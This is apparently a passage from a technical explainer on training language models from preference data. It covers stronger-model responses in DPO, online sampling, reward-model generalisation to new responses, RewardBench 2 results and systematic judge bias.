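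Unfamiliar responses can also come from a stronger model. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained a Mistral base model on comparisons between responses from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the model did better than when it was trained on comparisons between its own responses. Two models that had already learned to follow instructions did better with their own responses. A weak model may rarely write a good response, so it has more to gain from a stronger model's.

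New responses from the current policy can help even if nobody judges them. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that methods like DPO need data covering all policies to be sure of finding the best one, whereas reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy can work with partial coverage. Sampling lets the developer apply the KL penalty to the policy's own responses, including those outside the fixed data.

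### Where the comparison weakens

In the three-action example, action C has nothing in common with A and B unless we assume it does. But a new response shares words, facts and arguments with many that have been judged, and the reward model starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of text. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, the test prompts were all new, so the reward models had never seen any of the responses they scored. Choosing responses by those scores still raised the gold reward, and more data raised it further. Their theory assumes that the data give no information about a response that was never compared, which is too pessimistic for new responses like these.

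Broader pre-training may help more. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) first trains reward models at large scale to recognise differences between policies, and only then trains them on human preferences. These models predicted human choices better than five existing reward models on most tasks. But predicting people's choices between ordinary responses is easier than staying accurate on responses from a policy trained to score highly.

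Reward models also make mistakes that have little to do with coverage. On *RewardBench 2*, where random guessing is right 25% of the time, the best reward model picked the right response only 66% of the time when the prompt contained a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". The responses came from widely used language models and were not the product of training against a reward model.

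Some errors come from the judges. Random errors tend to average out, and Aouad and colleagues found much the same growth with data when noise had reversed a third of the judgements. But if judges consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model only learns that preference more accurately from more judgements. The same problem would arise if B's recorded average of 0.5 were wrong and its true value were 0.2. An agent that stayed strictly within the data would avoid C, choose B, and get less reward than the behaviour policy.
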